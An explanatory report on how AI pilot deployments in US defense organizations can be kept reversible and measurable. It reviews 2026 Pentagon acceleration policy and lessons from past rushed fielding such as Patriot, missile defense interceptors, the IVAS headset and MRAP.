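# Pilot deployments of AI in defense organizations: how to keep them reversible and learn from them

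## Pilots, testing and the order to deploy first

A pilot deployment, or pilot, is a limited use of a new tool in real work, with an end date, that an organization runs to decide whether to expand the use, change the tool or stop. Pilots have become more important with artificial intelligence (AI) because defense organizations, above all the US Department of Defense, now put many AI tools into use first and test them afterwards or at the same time. A pilot may therefore be the only time anyone finds out whether a tool helps. It may also be the last time the organization can easily withdraw it.

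In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A pilot's end date can slip, as it did for the Army's Data Operations Center, which is a new organization rather than an AI tool. The Army opened the center in April 2026 as a six-month pilot. In November it added 12 months to give senior leaders more time to decide the center's future, though officials were already working to make it more permanent, as Harper reported in *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (2026).

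A pilot serves its purpose only if it produces evidence and can be reversed. Both depend on the fallback, which is the way people did the work, or still can do it, without the tool. The baseline is the fallback's measured performance, and without it nobody can tell whether the tool improved anything. A rollback means withdrawing a tool, or one version of it, and returning to the fallback. A stop rule is a condition, written beforehand, that pauses or ends the pilot. A gate is a point the pilot may not pass until it has met a stated check. These are working definitions, and the checks that later sections build on them are drawn from official documents and past cases, not from an official standard.

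The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, a "secondary" designation under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The House of Representatives voted in July 2026 to make it the legal name, but the Senate had not yet acted when PBS's *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* appeared. The department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Most of the relevant documents still use the older name. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the office's website now lists only two officials.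 Spokespeople also would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform through which US forces combine intelligence data and plan operations, including targeting. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for a pilot, which they need to know before they can judge it.

### Four activities that look alike

A soldier with a new piece of software on the screen might be taking part in any of these:

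| Activity | Who uses the tool, and on what | What it can show | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The developer or a picked crew, on a prepared task | That the tool can do the task at all | Within hours or days |
| Experiment | Troops or staff, under conditions the organizer controls | Whether changing the tool or the method changes the result | With the trial |
| Pilot | A limited group of ordinary users, in real work | Whether the tool improves that work, and at what cost | On a date fixed beforehand, with a decision |
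| Fielding | Units, for real use, whether or not testing is finished | Nothing, unless somebody arranges to measure it | No set date |

Officials use the word "experimentation" more loosely. GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives Department of War staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In its AI strategy a month later, the department described the portal as "democratizing AI experimentation" among three million civilian and military personnel (Department of War, 2026). A release to the whole workforce is fielding, even if it is called experimentation. By September 2026, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

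### What testing and approval establish

The company or program office that builds a tool runs developer tests, which the Pentagon calls developmental testing. It runs them to find faults and check the tool against its specification, usually under conditions it knows well. In an operational test, ordinary users work with the tool under realistic conditions, with their normal workload and equipment and, where it matters, an opponent who interferes. The test measures whether the unit does its job, which depends only partly on the tool. Translation software can score well on clean recordings in every developer test and still be useless to a patrol with a bad radio link.

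Congress created an independent office in 1983, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational tests of major systems and report on them separately from the officials who buy those systems. The Defense Department cut the office's staff sharply in 2025. Federal law requires an operational test before a major weapons program goes into full-rate production. That rule usually doesn't cover small software tools, so whether one gets an operational test depends on the department's policy and the people running the program.

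Authority to operate is the formal security approval a system needs before it runs on a military network. It concerns the protection of data and the network. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, together with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before ChatGPT's arrival. Both models had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That clearance gives a logistics officer some assurance about where a supply plan goes once it is entered in the chat window, but none about the quality of the plan the model returns.

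### The fast buying routes

The Pentagon's standard process for buying a major system can take a decade or more, and Congress has opened several ways around it.

The middle tier of acquisition, which dates from 2015, lets rapid prototyping and rapid fielding programs skip many steps of the standard process. A prototyping program should produce something usable in the field within five years. A fielding program should begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

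The software pathway, in use since 2020, is designed for software that is never finished. A program has about a year from its first funding to show a version fit for operational use, and then delivers new capability at least once a year. Testing takes place throughout the work.

Other transaction agreements are contracts outside most federal procurement rules. They are common for prototypes and attractive to companies that do not normally sell to the government. If the department picked the vendor competitively and the vendor completes the prototype successfully, the department can award it a production contract without a new competition. If the agreement defines success as delivering working software, the department can award that contract before anyone has measured the software's effect on users' work.

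None of these routes forbids testing, but they remove some of the fixed points at which someone outside the program would have demanded it. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors to plan for greater reliance on such agreements and on rapid prototyping and fielding, with user feedback arriving in days.

### The memo of 9 January 2026

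The clearest statement of the policy is a six-page memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth sent to the department's senior leaders on 9 January 2026. It was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in four years, and its 2023 predecessor had also stressed rapid adoption of commercial models, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out. The 2026 memo gave more specific orders.

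Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and an effort to build AI agents for battle management, and gave them six months to produce a first demonstration by users. The order requires CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. CDAO must also define measures of "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for the seven projects and report on them every month.

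Hegseth orders the elimination of "blockers" to data sharing, authorities to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring, and of "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". For testing, this could mean removing obstacles such as a queue for a test range, so that more tests happen sooner. But the words "other policies that inhibit" suggest that testing rules are themselves among the blockers. Hegseth's speech three days later did not settle the question. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account by Lopez, reports him as saying that barriers to these same activities now count as "operational risks". A program manager could cite either text to justify speeding up a test or dropping it.

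A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to clear blockers. It sits under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to whom CDAO has also reported since August 2025. The Board can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning any rule that the department or the executive branch made for itself. It cannot waive an act of Congress, but the department itself probably made most of the rules that would require a small AI tool to be tested.

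This approach rests on Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues what its designers and users intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he was accepting models that sometimes do not. But the memo does not define the word and elsewhere uses it only for policies that fit one another, so he may have meant that offices need not all agree before acting. Either way, the claim covers every use of AI, although it can be true for a tool that drafts travel forms and false for one that nominates targets.

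The same memo contains much that a careful tester would want. The Department of War intends to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback "within days not years". CDAO must set criteria for robust experiments and define metrics of usage and mission impact, which are to be the main basis for decisions to fund or retire a tool. Program managers must insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to replace a component without the original contractor's help.

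All of these measures help, within limits. Quick feedback from operators reveals crashes, clumsy menus and obvious nonsense, but an analyst cannot report an error that nobody noticed. Usage is far easier to count than impact, but it does not measure impact. Modular design makes it simpler to replace one vendor's model with another's, but it does not ensure that people can work without a model. The memo also orders a funding review for exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which could discourage the period of work without the tool that a baseline requires. A comparison of the tool with the fallback should survive such a review, but a commander may not want to take the risk.

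In June 2026 President Trump extended the push to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, be made broadly available "without delay". It also requires rigorous testing and controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, complain that the president named no office to provide this assurance and directed no money to it. They also write that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the 30-day rule is Hegseth's, and the memorandum's public text sets no such deadline.

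Deployment has lagged well behind the orders. Hegseth promised Grok on GenAI.mil by the end of January, and it arrived seven months later. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that ChatGPT was due in "early July", but it came at the end of August. Kane and Chaudhry report that the pace-setting projects missed the July deadline for their first demonstrations, and as of mid-August the department had made no statement on their status.

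### The case for speed

A serious argument for moving fast is that waiting also harms people. While a tool is being tested, people keep working the old way and making errors at the old rate, and no one investigates whether the testing schedule is to blame. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq filed an urgent request for more than a thousand mine-resistant trucks. Roadside bombs were then the main killer of US troops there, but the Pentagon did not make the vehicles its top buying priority until May 2007. The number of deaths caused by the delay is disputed, but it is hard to doubt that some soldiers who died in lighter vehicles would have lived in heavier ones.

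Long tests are a particular problem for AI because commercial developers replace their best models every few months. By the time a year-long test ends, nobody would still choose the model that was tested. Hegseth's complaint about working with models that are "months or years old" is fair. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the policy, agree that generative models change too often for the traditional approach of testing once and deploying forever. They also call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue.

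The White House justifies acceleration partly by claiming that competitors are fielding AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by describing a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", Graham reported. A more careful test program will not close the gap if an opponent's forces learn from use every week and one's own learn once a year.

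That last argument, which is about learning, is the strongest. Laboratory tests cannot reproduce the conditions in a headquarters at three in the morning, so some faults appear only in real use, and early deployment helps find them sooner.

### What fast use leaves out

Widespread use of a tool does not by itself show whether the tool helps. Suppose a headquarters gives all its staff a drafting tool on the same day. A month later it can count log-ins and ask people whether they like the tool. It cannot tell whether orders now go out faster or with fewer mistakes, because nobody timed the old process and no section still works without the tool. The tool may be excellent, but the headquarters lost the chance to find out when it gave the tool to everyone at once. GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users show that people want the portal or have orders to try it. Neither that figure nor a monthly report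 on deployment velocity measures the quality of their work.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that compressing evaluation to meet a 30-day deadline also defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and in the field they work around systems they distrust.

Wide use is also hard to undo. People stop practicing the old method, managers reassign the staff who used it, and other software comes to depend on the tool's output. The department faced this difficulty in 2026 with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which had for a time been the only vendor of frontier models authorized for the department's most highly classified networks. By February the two had fallen out over contract terms because the company wanted to bar mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. Claude was still in use in the Maven Smart System when the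 campaign against Iran began at the end of that month. Around the beginning of March, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of all national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the fast-tracked migration of classified work was still not complete in September.

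The removal took more than half a year, even though top leadership had ordered it and rival models were available to take over. Going back to working without a model would have required people who still knew how to do the job by hand.

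## How fast fielding has failed and what would have caught it

The US military has often rushed equipment into use, and investigators have documented some of the results well. Four of the five cases below are failures: the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, the interceptors that guard the United States against long-range missiles, the Army's IVAS headset, and an Army command-and-control prototype. The fifth is the mine-resistant truck that Marines in Iraq requested in 2005, which the Pentagon eventually bought fast and well. For each case, this section covers what the military skipped, how the fault showed up, what it took to undo, and which check would have caught it.

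These cases are on record because people died or a great deal of money was at stake. Boards of inquiry don't investigate tools that arrived early and worked. The cases therefore show how rushed fielding fails, but not how often.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them by flight path and other signs. In automatic mode, the system then fires unless the crew stops it. The Army had used Patriot since the 1980s, but in early 2003 it was sending units with a new interceptor, the PAC-3, to the Gulf. Flight International reported that the Pentagon was also speeding up production, although problems in operational testing had delayed the decision on full-rate production until 2004.

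On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The jet's identification transponder had failed without the crew's knowledge, and the battery had not loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its soldiers saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute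 to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

After that, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before firing, so they put launchers on standby, which kept Patriot from firing automatically. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this improvised safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, homed in on a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A short rehearsal of the standby procedure could have shown that moving launchers to "ready" would let them fire automatically.

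The Army had plenty of warning before the shootdowns. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of them at the request of the general in charge of air defense. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed, without testing, that crews would compensate for the errors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the system for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

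The operational test of the PAC-3 version was also too small. The coalition took about 60 batteries to war, but DOT&E wrote in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* (2004) that the testers could test only one battery at a time because they had only one simulator.

Rare errors add up when a system is used at scale. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in the areas it defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would then report about four false missiles, compared with nine real ones, and a test with 100 sorties would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that with possibly millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, even very unlikely failures could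 kill someone. A tool can be dangerous in these conditions even if it does its main job well. The Board also called the missile defense a "substantial success", since Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none did any damage.

Shadow mode, which means running a tool on live data while nobody acts on its output, is the right check for this fault. Patriot crews could have tracked the crowded airspace of a large exercise with their launchers off and counted the friendly aircraft that the software labeled as missiles. DOT&E recommended testing in such exercises in 2004 and still listed the recommendation as unfinished ten years later.

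The Army needed a stop rule, such as no automatic firing until the count of misclassifications fell below a stated number. The count alone would not have been enough, because the Army already knew about the misclassifications. Known faults can be ranked, and one that can make the system fire on its own side belongs at the top. Somebody should have to fix it, work around it or accept the risk in writing before deployment. The Army could have done this without hindsight and without waiting to fix every known fault, which would keep any complex weapon from being fielded.

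Three airmen died, and the correction also weakened defense against ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held firing authority in 2017. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a later modification, Weapon Safe, that requires the crew to consent to each engagement. The repair was also slow. In the 2006 test of software meant to correct the faults, the conditions that lead to friendly fire were still "all-too-frequent".

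Researchers disagree about the root cause. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames a development process in which the contractor, Raytheon, heard from users only when the design was nearly finished and could no longer be changed. Another theory is that fast, tightly connected systems inevitably fail in unforeseeable ways. That fits the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown, but not the identification faults, which pilots feared before the war. Others emphasize inexperienced crews, but Ding replies that better crews would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. Hawley puts more weight on training but also blames design decisions made years earlier. A test with ordinary crews in crowded airspace would have exposed the danger whichever explanation is right.

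### Missile defense, from 2004

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to put a first defense against long-range missiles in place by 2004. The Missile Defense Agency did so with a handful of ground-based interceptors. Each is a rocket that releases a "kill vehicle", which must steer itself into a warhead above the atmosphere at a closing speed of up to 10 kilometers per second. To meet the deadline, the agency designed, tested, built and installed the interceptors at the same time, a practice known as concurrency.

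The Missile Defense Agency knew which tests it was postponing. In August 2000, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had made 50 recommendations for the test program. *Missile Defense* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the agency was addressing most of the recommendations on flight testing but would not finish many of them before fielding began. One of these was to add launch sites and intercept areas, which would have let testers try a wider range of attacks. The agency delivered the first interceptor in 2004, but that version did not hit a target until 2006. By then, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) had described the performance of some fielded interceptors as questionable.

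The upgraded interceptor went worse. The agency committed to it in 2004, before showing that the first version worked. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) reports that the agency built and delivered 12 of the upgraded interceptors although both attempts to test the design had failed. In the second failure, excessive vibration upset the guidance unit. The agency halted deliveries and began a redesign. The expected cost of flight tests to confirm the upgrade rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, and a program official estimated that retrofitting the ten remaining interceptors would cost around $18 million each. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2014) put the cost of demonstrating and fixing the upgraded interceptors at $1.309 billion. The redesigned version hit its target in June 2014, but the agency had meant the upgrade to be ready in fiscal year 2009.

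Unreliable interceptors also reduced the number of warheads the system could engage. According to a 2015 GAO report, the agency acknowledged that commanders would have to fire more interceptors at each threat because they expected some to fail in flight. With 30 interceptors in the ground, two shots per warhead cover 15 warheads, but four shots cover only seven. Extra shots are also a poor remedy for a design fault. Four interceptors give a 94% chance of at least one hit if each independently has an even chance of working, but if all four share a guidance unit that vibrates too much, the fourth may well miss for the same reason as the first.

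Defenders of the early date can reasonably argue that the first few interceptors were better than nothing, even if unreliable, since the country had no other defense and North Korea would keep developing missiles in the meantime. That argument is much weaker for 12 copies of an upgrade that had never hit a target, because the older version was already in its silos. DOT&E later judged the system capable of stopping a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove* (2016) reported that, in the same season, GAO called the flight tests "insufficient" to show a useful defense.

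Building only enough interceptors of a new version to test it, and buying more only after that version had hit a target, would have contained most of this damage. Suppliers do lose workers when a production line stops, and restarting it costs money. GAO nonetheless repeatedly recommended that production wait for test results. The Pentagon objected on one such occasion that waiting "would unacceptably increase the risk" to its order to have 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*. Officials could meet that order by installing 44 interceptors, whether or not they worked.

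GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) records a fiscal year 2019 test in which the agency fired two interceptors at one target. This was about 15 years after the first interceptor was installed. In August 2019 the agency canceled a redesigned kill vehicle. Its plan for the successor interceptor again overlapped design with production, according to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024).

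### The IVAS headset, 2021–2022

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a headset that Microsoft developed for the Army from its HoloLens goggles. It lays maps, night vision and the positions of other soldiers over the wearer's view. The Army used two fast routes for it, the middle tier of acquisition and an other transaction agreement. In March 2021, 14 months before the operational test, the Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years.

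The Army had collected tens of thousands of hours of soldiers' feedback on successive prototypes. But the Defense Department's inspector general found in April 2022 that program officials had never defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach, so no survey result would have obliged them to stop. The inspector general warned that the Army might spend the whole $21.9 billion on a system that soldiers did not want to use. This qualifies Ding's argument for early feedback and the 2026 strategy's promise of feedback within days, because officials need to set a threshold before they can use feedback to decide whether a program should continue.

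An Army unit took part in the headset's operational test in May and June 2022. DOT&E found that soldiers on a live-fire range hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS than with their existing equipment. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours.

The reversal was slow but not disastrous. In the next budget, Congress refused most of the $400 million the Army wanted for more headsets and allowed $40 million for an improved version. The Army used the first headsets for training, Microsoft redesigned the device, and in 2025 the defense company Anduril took over the program. The $21.9 billion was a spending ceiling, not an order, so the Army lost only a small part of it. Soldiers still had their old night-vision goggles, and none had to fight in the new headset.

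The live-fire comparison was a good check, but it came too late. It compared how well soldiers shot with the headset and with the fallback, which matters to an infantry unit, and it needed a range, some prototypes and ordinary soldiers. The Army could have run a small version before it signed the production agreement, and required soldiers to shoot at least as well with the headset as without it. That trial would not have settled every question about comfort or reliability, but it would have caught a headset that made soldiers shoot worse.

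### The command-and-control prototype, 2025

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's effort to replace separate command systems with shared data and software. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, rated the early version "very high risk" in an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no proper record of what they did. The developers had also allowed outside companies' applications onto the system without a full security review, and one of these had 25 high-severity flaws.

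The memo reached the press about a month later. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the review had helped the Army find and fix the weaknesses, and officials said they had dealt with the serious ones within weeks. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. These statements may all be true, since a prototype can be very insecure in early September and much safer in October. Software can sometimes be fixed quickly. Ding describes how the Air Force's software unit, Kessel Run, restored an overloaded flight-planning tool during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its engineers made several fixes in 12 hours, testing changes in a separate copy first while liaison officers passed on what users needed.

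However, the public evidence that the Army fixed the prototype comes only from the Army and its contractors. A dated second assessment by the same office, listing the closed faults, would have been much stronger evidence. A patch also cannot undo every effect of one of the faults. If a system keeps no record of who opened what, nobody can later establish whether someone saw data they should not have seen.

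This is the mildest of the four failures because a check caught it while one division was using a prototype. Developers had skipped access limits, activity logs and the vetting of outside applications, and a short security check before the first real data went in would have covered all three. The review required for an authority to operate exists to find such faults. Hegseth's order to clear "blockers" to that approval could speed up the review, which would be welcome, but the Army had learned four months earlier what faults it might miss without a review.

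### MRAP, the success

The mine-resistant, ambush-protected truck, or MRAP, has a high, V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a roadside bomb. After the two-year delay, the purchase went very quickly. GAO told Congress in October 2009 that the department had succeeded by using proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum and buying from several makers. The Marine Corps, which ran the purchase, signed contracts with nine companies in January 2007 and ordered four vehicles from each for testing. Larger orders followed in steps as results came in, while longer tests of reliability and of use by troops continued during deliveries.

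The steps did not always happen in sequence. The Marines ordered 100 trucks from Oshkosh before its design had passed, then canceled the order that summer when the truck fell short. They could cancel without stopping the program because other makers were delivering.

MRAP was as concurrent as missile defense, so concurrency alone cannot explain why MRAP went well and missile defense went badly. The difference lies mostly in how quickly each program could test what mattered most. MRAP testers could find out whether a hull protects its passengers by blowing up a few trucks on a range. They did that early and left slower questions, such as how often the truck breaks down, for later. An intercept test takes months or years to prepare and yields a single result. The trucks also relied on known engineering, and mechanics could refit them in the field. In an AI pilot, if a quick test can detect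 the fault that would do the most harm, that test should come before first use, and the other tests can run during use.

Fast fielding caused problems even here. The trucks were heavy and top-heavy, and some rolled over. Buying several makes required several sets of spare parts and training courses for mechanics. The early models handled so badly on Afghanistan's poor roads that in 2009 the Pentagon began buying a lighter version. By then Congress had provided more than $22 billion for over 16,000 vehicles.

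It is also uncertain how many lives the trucks saved. *The MRAP Boondoggle* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2012) compared casualties across Army units as their vehicles changed. It found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with moderately armored ones had saved lives, but that moving from those to MRAPs had made no appreciable difference. The Pentagon rejected this finding and credited the trucks with saving many lives. The hull's ability to survive a blast is not in serious doubt. But commanders sent MRAPs where the danger was greatest, which makes casualty figures hard to compare, and nobody had set up a comparison beforehand. Withholding armor from some units for an experiment would have been indefensible. But the trucks arrived in batches, and recording which units had them, on which routes and from which date, would have helped with a comparison without delaying anyone.

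### The cases against the checks

Each check below was missing, late or too weak in at least one of the failures.

| Case | Realistic test before wide use | Known fault blocks the next step | Quantity grows with results | Fallback ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | Too small: one battery at a time | No | No link to the misclassification fault | Partly: launchers on standby, but with a trap in the procedure |
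| Missile defense | No: first intercept two years after first delivery | Only after two failed tests of the upgrade | No | None for the first version; the older interceptors for the upgrade |
| IVAS | Late: 14 months after the production agreement | No: no minimum for user acceptance | Only once Congress cut the money | Yes: existing night-vision goggles |
| Command-and-control prototype | Security review during prototyping | Yes, by the Army's account | Yes: one division first | Yes: older command systems |
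| MRAP | Blast tests early, other tests alongside | Yes: a canceled order | Mostly | Yes: armored Humvees, with less protection |

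## Sorting uses by what can be undone

A fallback lets people stop using a tool, but it does not undo the effects of having acted on the tool's output. Soldiers could go back from the IVAS headset to their old goggles. Engineers could patch Patriot's software, but three airmen had already died partly because of it.

Anyone planning a pilot therefore has to ask separately whether the organization can withdraw the tool and whether it can undo the tool's effects, because the answers often differ. A drafting assistant with two million users is hard to withdraw, though its users can correct almost any sentence it wrote. A single headquarters can switch off a targeting aid in an afternoon, but the strikes it helped to plan are permanent. It took more than half a year just to withdraw Claude from Maven.

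The table sorts common military uses by how hard it is to undo their effects. It is a working order, not an official scale.

| Use | A typical error | What would undo it | Time left to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting text | A memo cites a rule that does not exist | A corrected memo | Days or weeks, until someone acts on the memo |
| Maintenance forecasts, which predict when a part will fail | Mechanics replace a good part, or leave a worn one in | Money in the first case; nothing, if the worn part fails in flight | Until the next inspection or flight |
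| Intelligence triage, which picks what an analyst looks at first | An important image ends up at the bottom of the pile | A second search of the stored images, if the event is not over | Hours or days |
| Target nomination | A school or clinic goes onto a strike list | Taking it off the list | Until the strike |
| Weapon release | The weapon fires at the wrong object | Nothing | Seconds at most |

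A use's place in the table depends mostly on how much time passes between the output and an irreversible action, and on whether someone independent reviews the output in that time. The same software can therefore appear in several rows. A chatbot that is harmless enough when it fills in travel forms is no longer so when it drafts an evacuation order. A maintenance forecast is fairly safe while mechanics keep up their scheduled inspections, but much less safe once a squadron cancels them to save money.

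Triage is the easiest use to misjudge because it looks like clerical help. Few analysts will go back to the images the software ranked last, even though they can, because they have no sign that they missed something.

The table's distinctions matter even if every output eventually contributes to something lethal, because some outputs get more human checking first. A logistics memo can end up shaping an attack, but several people will normally have read it and checked it against other information by then, whereas a nominated target may get one short look.

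### How a temporary tool leaves permanent changes

Even a tool classed as harmless can leave changes behind. Leaked data is the clearest example, because ending the pilot does not recover stolen footage. Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the National Defense University, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that AI gives adversaries new opportunities to steal and corrupt military data.

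Skills can fade without anyone noticing. Service members usually change posts every few years, so after three years with a tool, an office may have nobody who has ever done the job by hand. Abolishing posts is even harder to undo. A budget office can delete a position in a day, but filling it again means recruiting someone, waiting for a security clearance and training them.

Budgets can also make a tool permanent. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes how the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure long-term funding. After that, the tool continues unless someone decides to stop it.

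An enemy who learns that software is searching for vehicles will also adapt, by hiding them under nets or putting out decoys. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The nets stay up after the tool is withdrawn, and they also hide vehicles from human analysts. The fallback may then work worse than it did before the pilot, in which case a baseline from before the pilot would overstate its performance.

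### What the chance to stop is worth

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Flooding a valley for a dam is permanent, but a planner who waits can still build the dam later. A planner who compares only the expected costs and benefits of building today will build too often, because this leaves out the value of being able to choose again with better information. This value, called option value, exists even for a planner who does not mind risk.

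The same reasoning applies to an AI tool. Suppose a tool has a 0.6 probability of working. The organization gains 100 if the tool works, loses 150 if it fails, and gets zero if it goes without the tool. A pilot delays wider use, which reduces the gain by a tenth, but it limits the loss to 15.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field everywhere, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 | 0 |
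| Run a pilot first | 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 15 | 48 |
| Field everywhere, reversible at a loss of 15 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 | 54 |
| The same, but people notice only half of failures | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 150) | 27 |

If full fielding cannot be reversed, it is worth no more than not using the tool at all, and a pilot is clearly better. A pilot wastes a little time when the organization can easily reverse full fielding. This is the best argument for Hegseth's approach, and it is sound for many office tools.

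But the 54 assumes that someone notices every failure. An organization cannot reverse a fault it does not know about, so easy reversal justifies fast fielding only where people detect the faults. Each unnoticed failure incurs the full 150. With these numbers, immediate fielding beats a pilot that catches every failure only if people notice at least 89% of failures.

If a pilot catches only half of failures and the organization then fields the tool everywhere, the pilot is worth 21, less than the 27 from fielding at once, because it took time and taught too little. In this example, a pilot is worth the delay only if it raises the share of failures noticed by more than 11 percentage points. A pilot that only records log-ins and positive feedback will not do that.

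The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. Delay removes only a tenth of the gain here, but it removed much more for the mine-resistant trucks in Iraq. If delay removes half the gain, a perfect pilot is worth 24, slightly less than even the fielding that misses half its failures. Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives while the planner waits. An organization learns very little from an AI tool it isn't using, so for such tools the argument supports small, reversible use over waiting.

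A failure also has to be noticed in time to correct it. For a drafting tool, finding an error a week later is often soon enough. If an error in target nomination is found only after the strike, finding it can at best help prevent another.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

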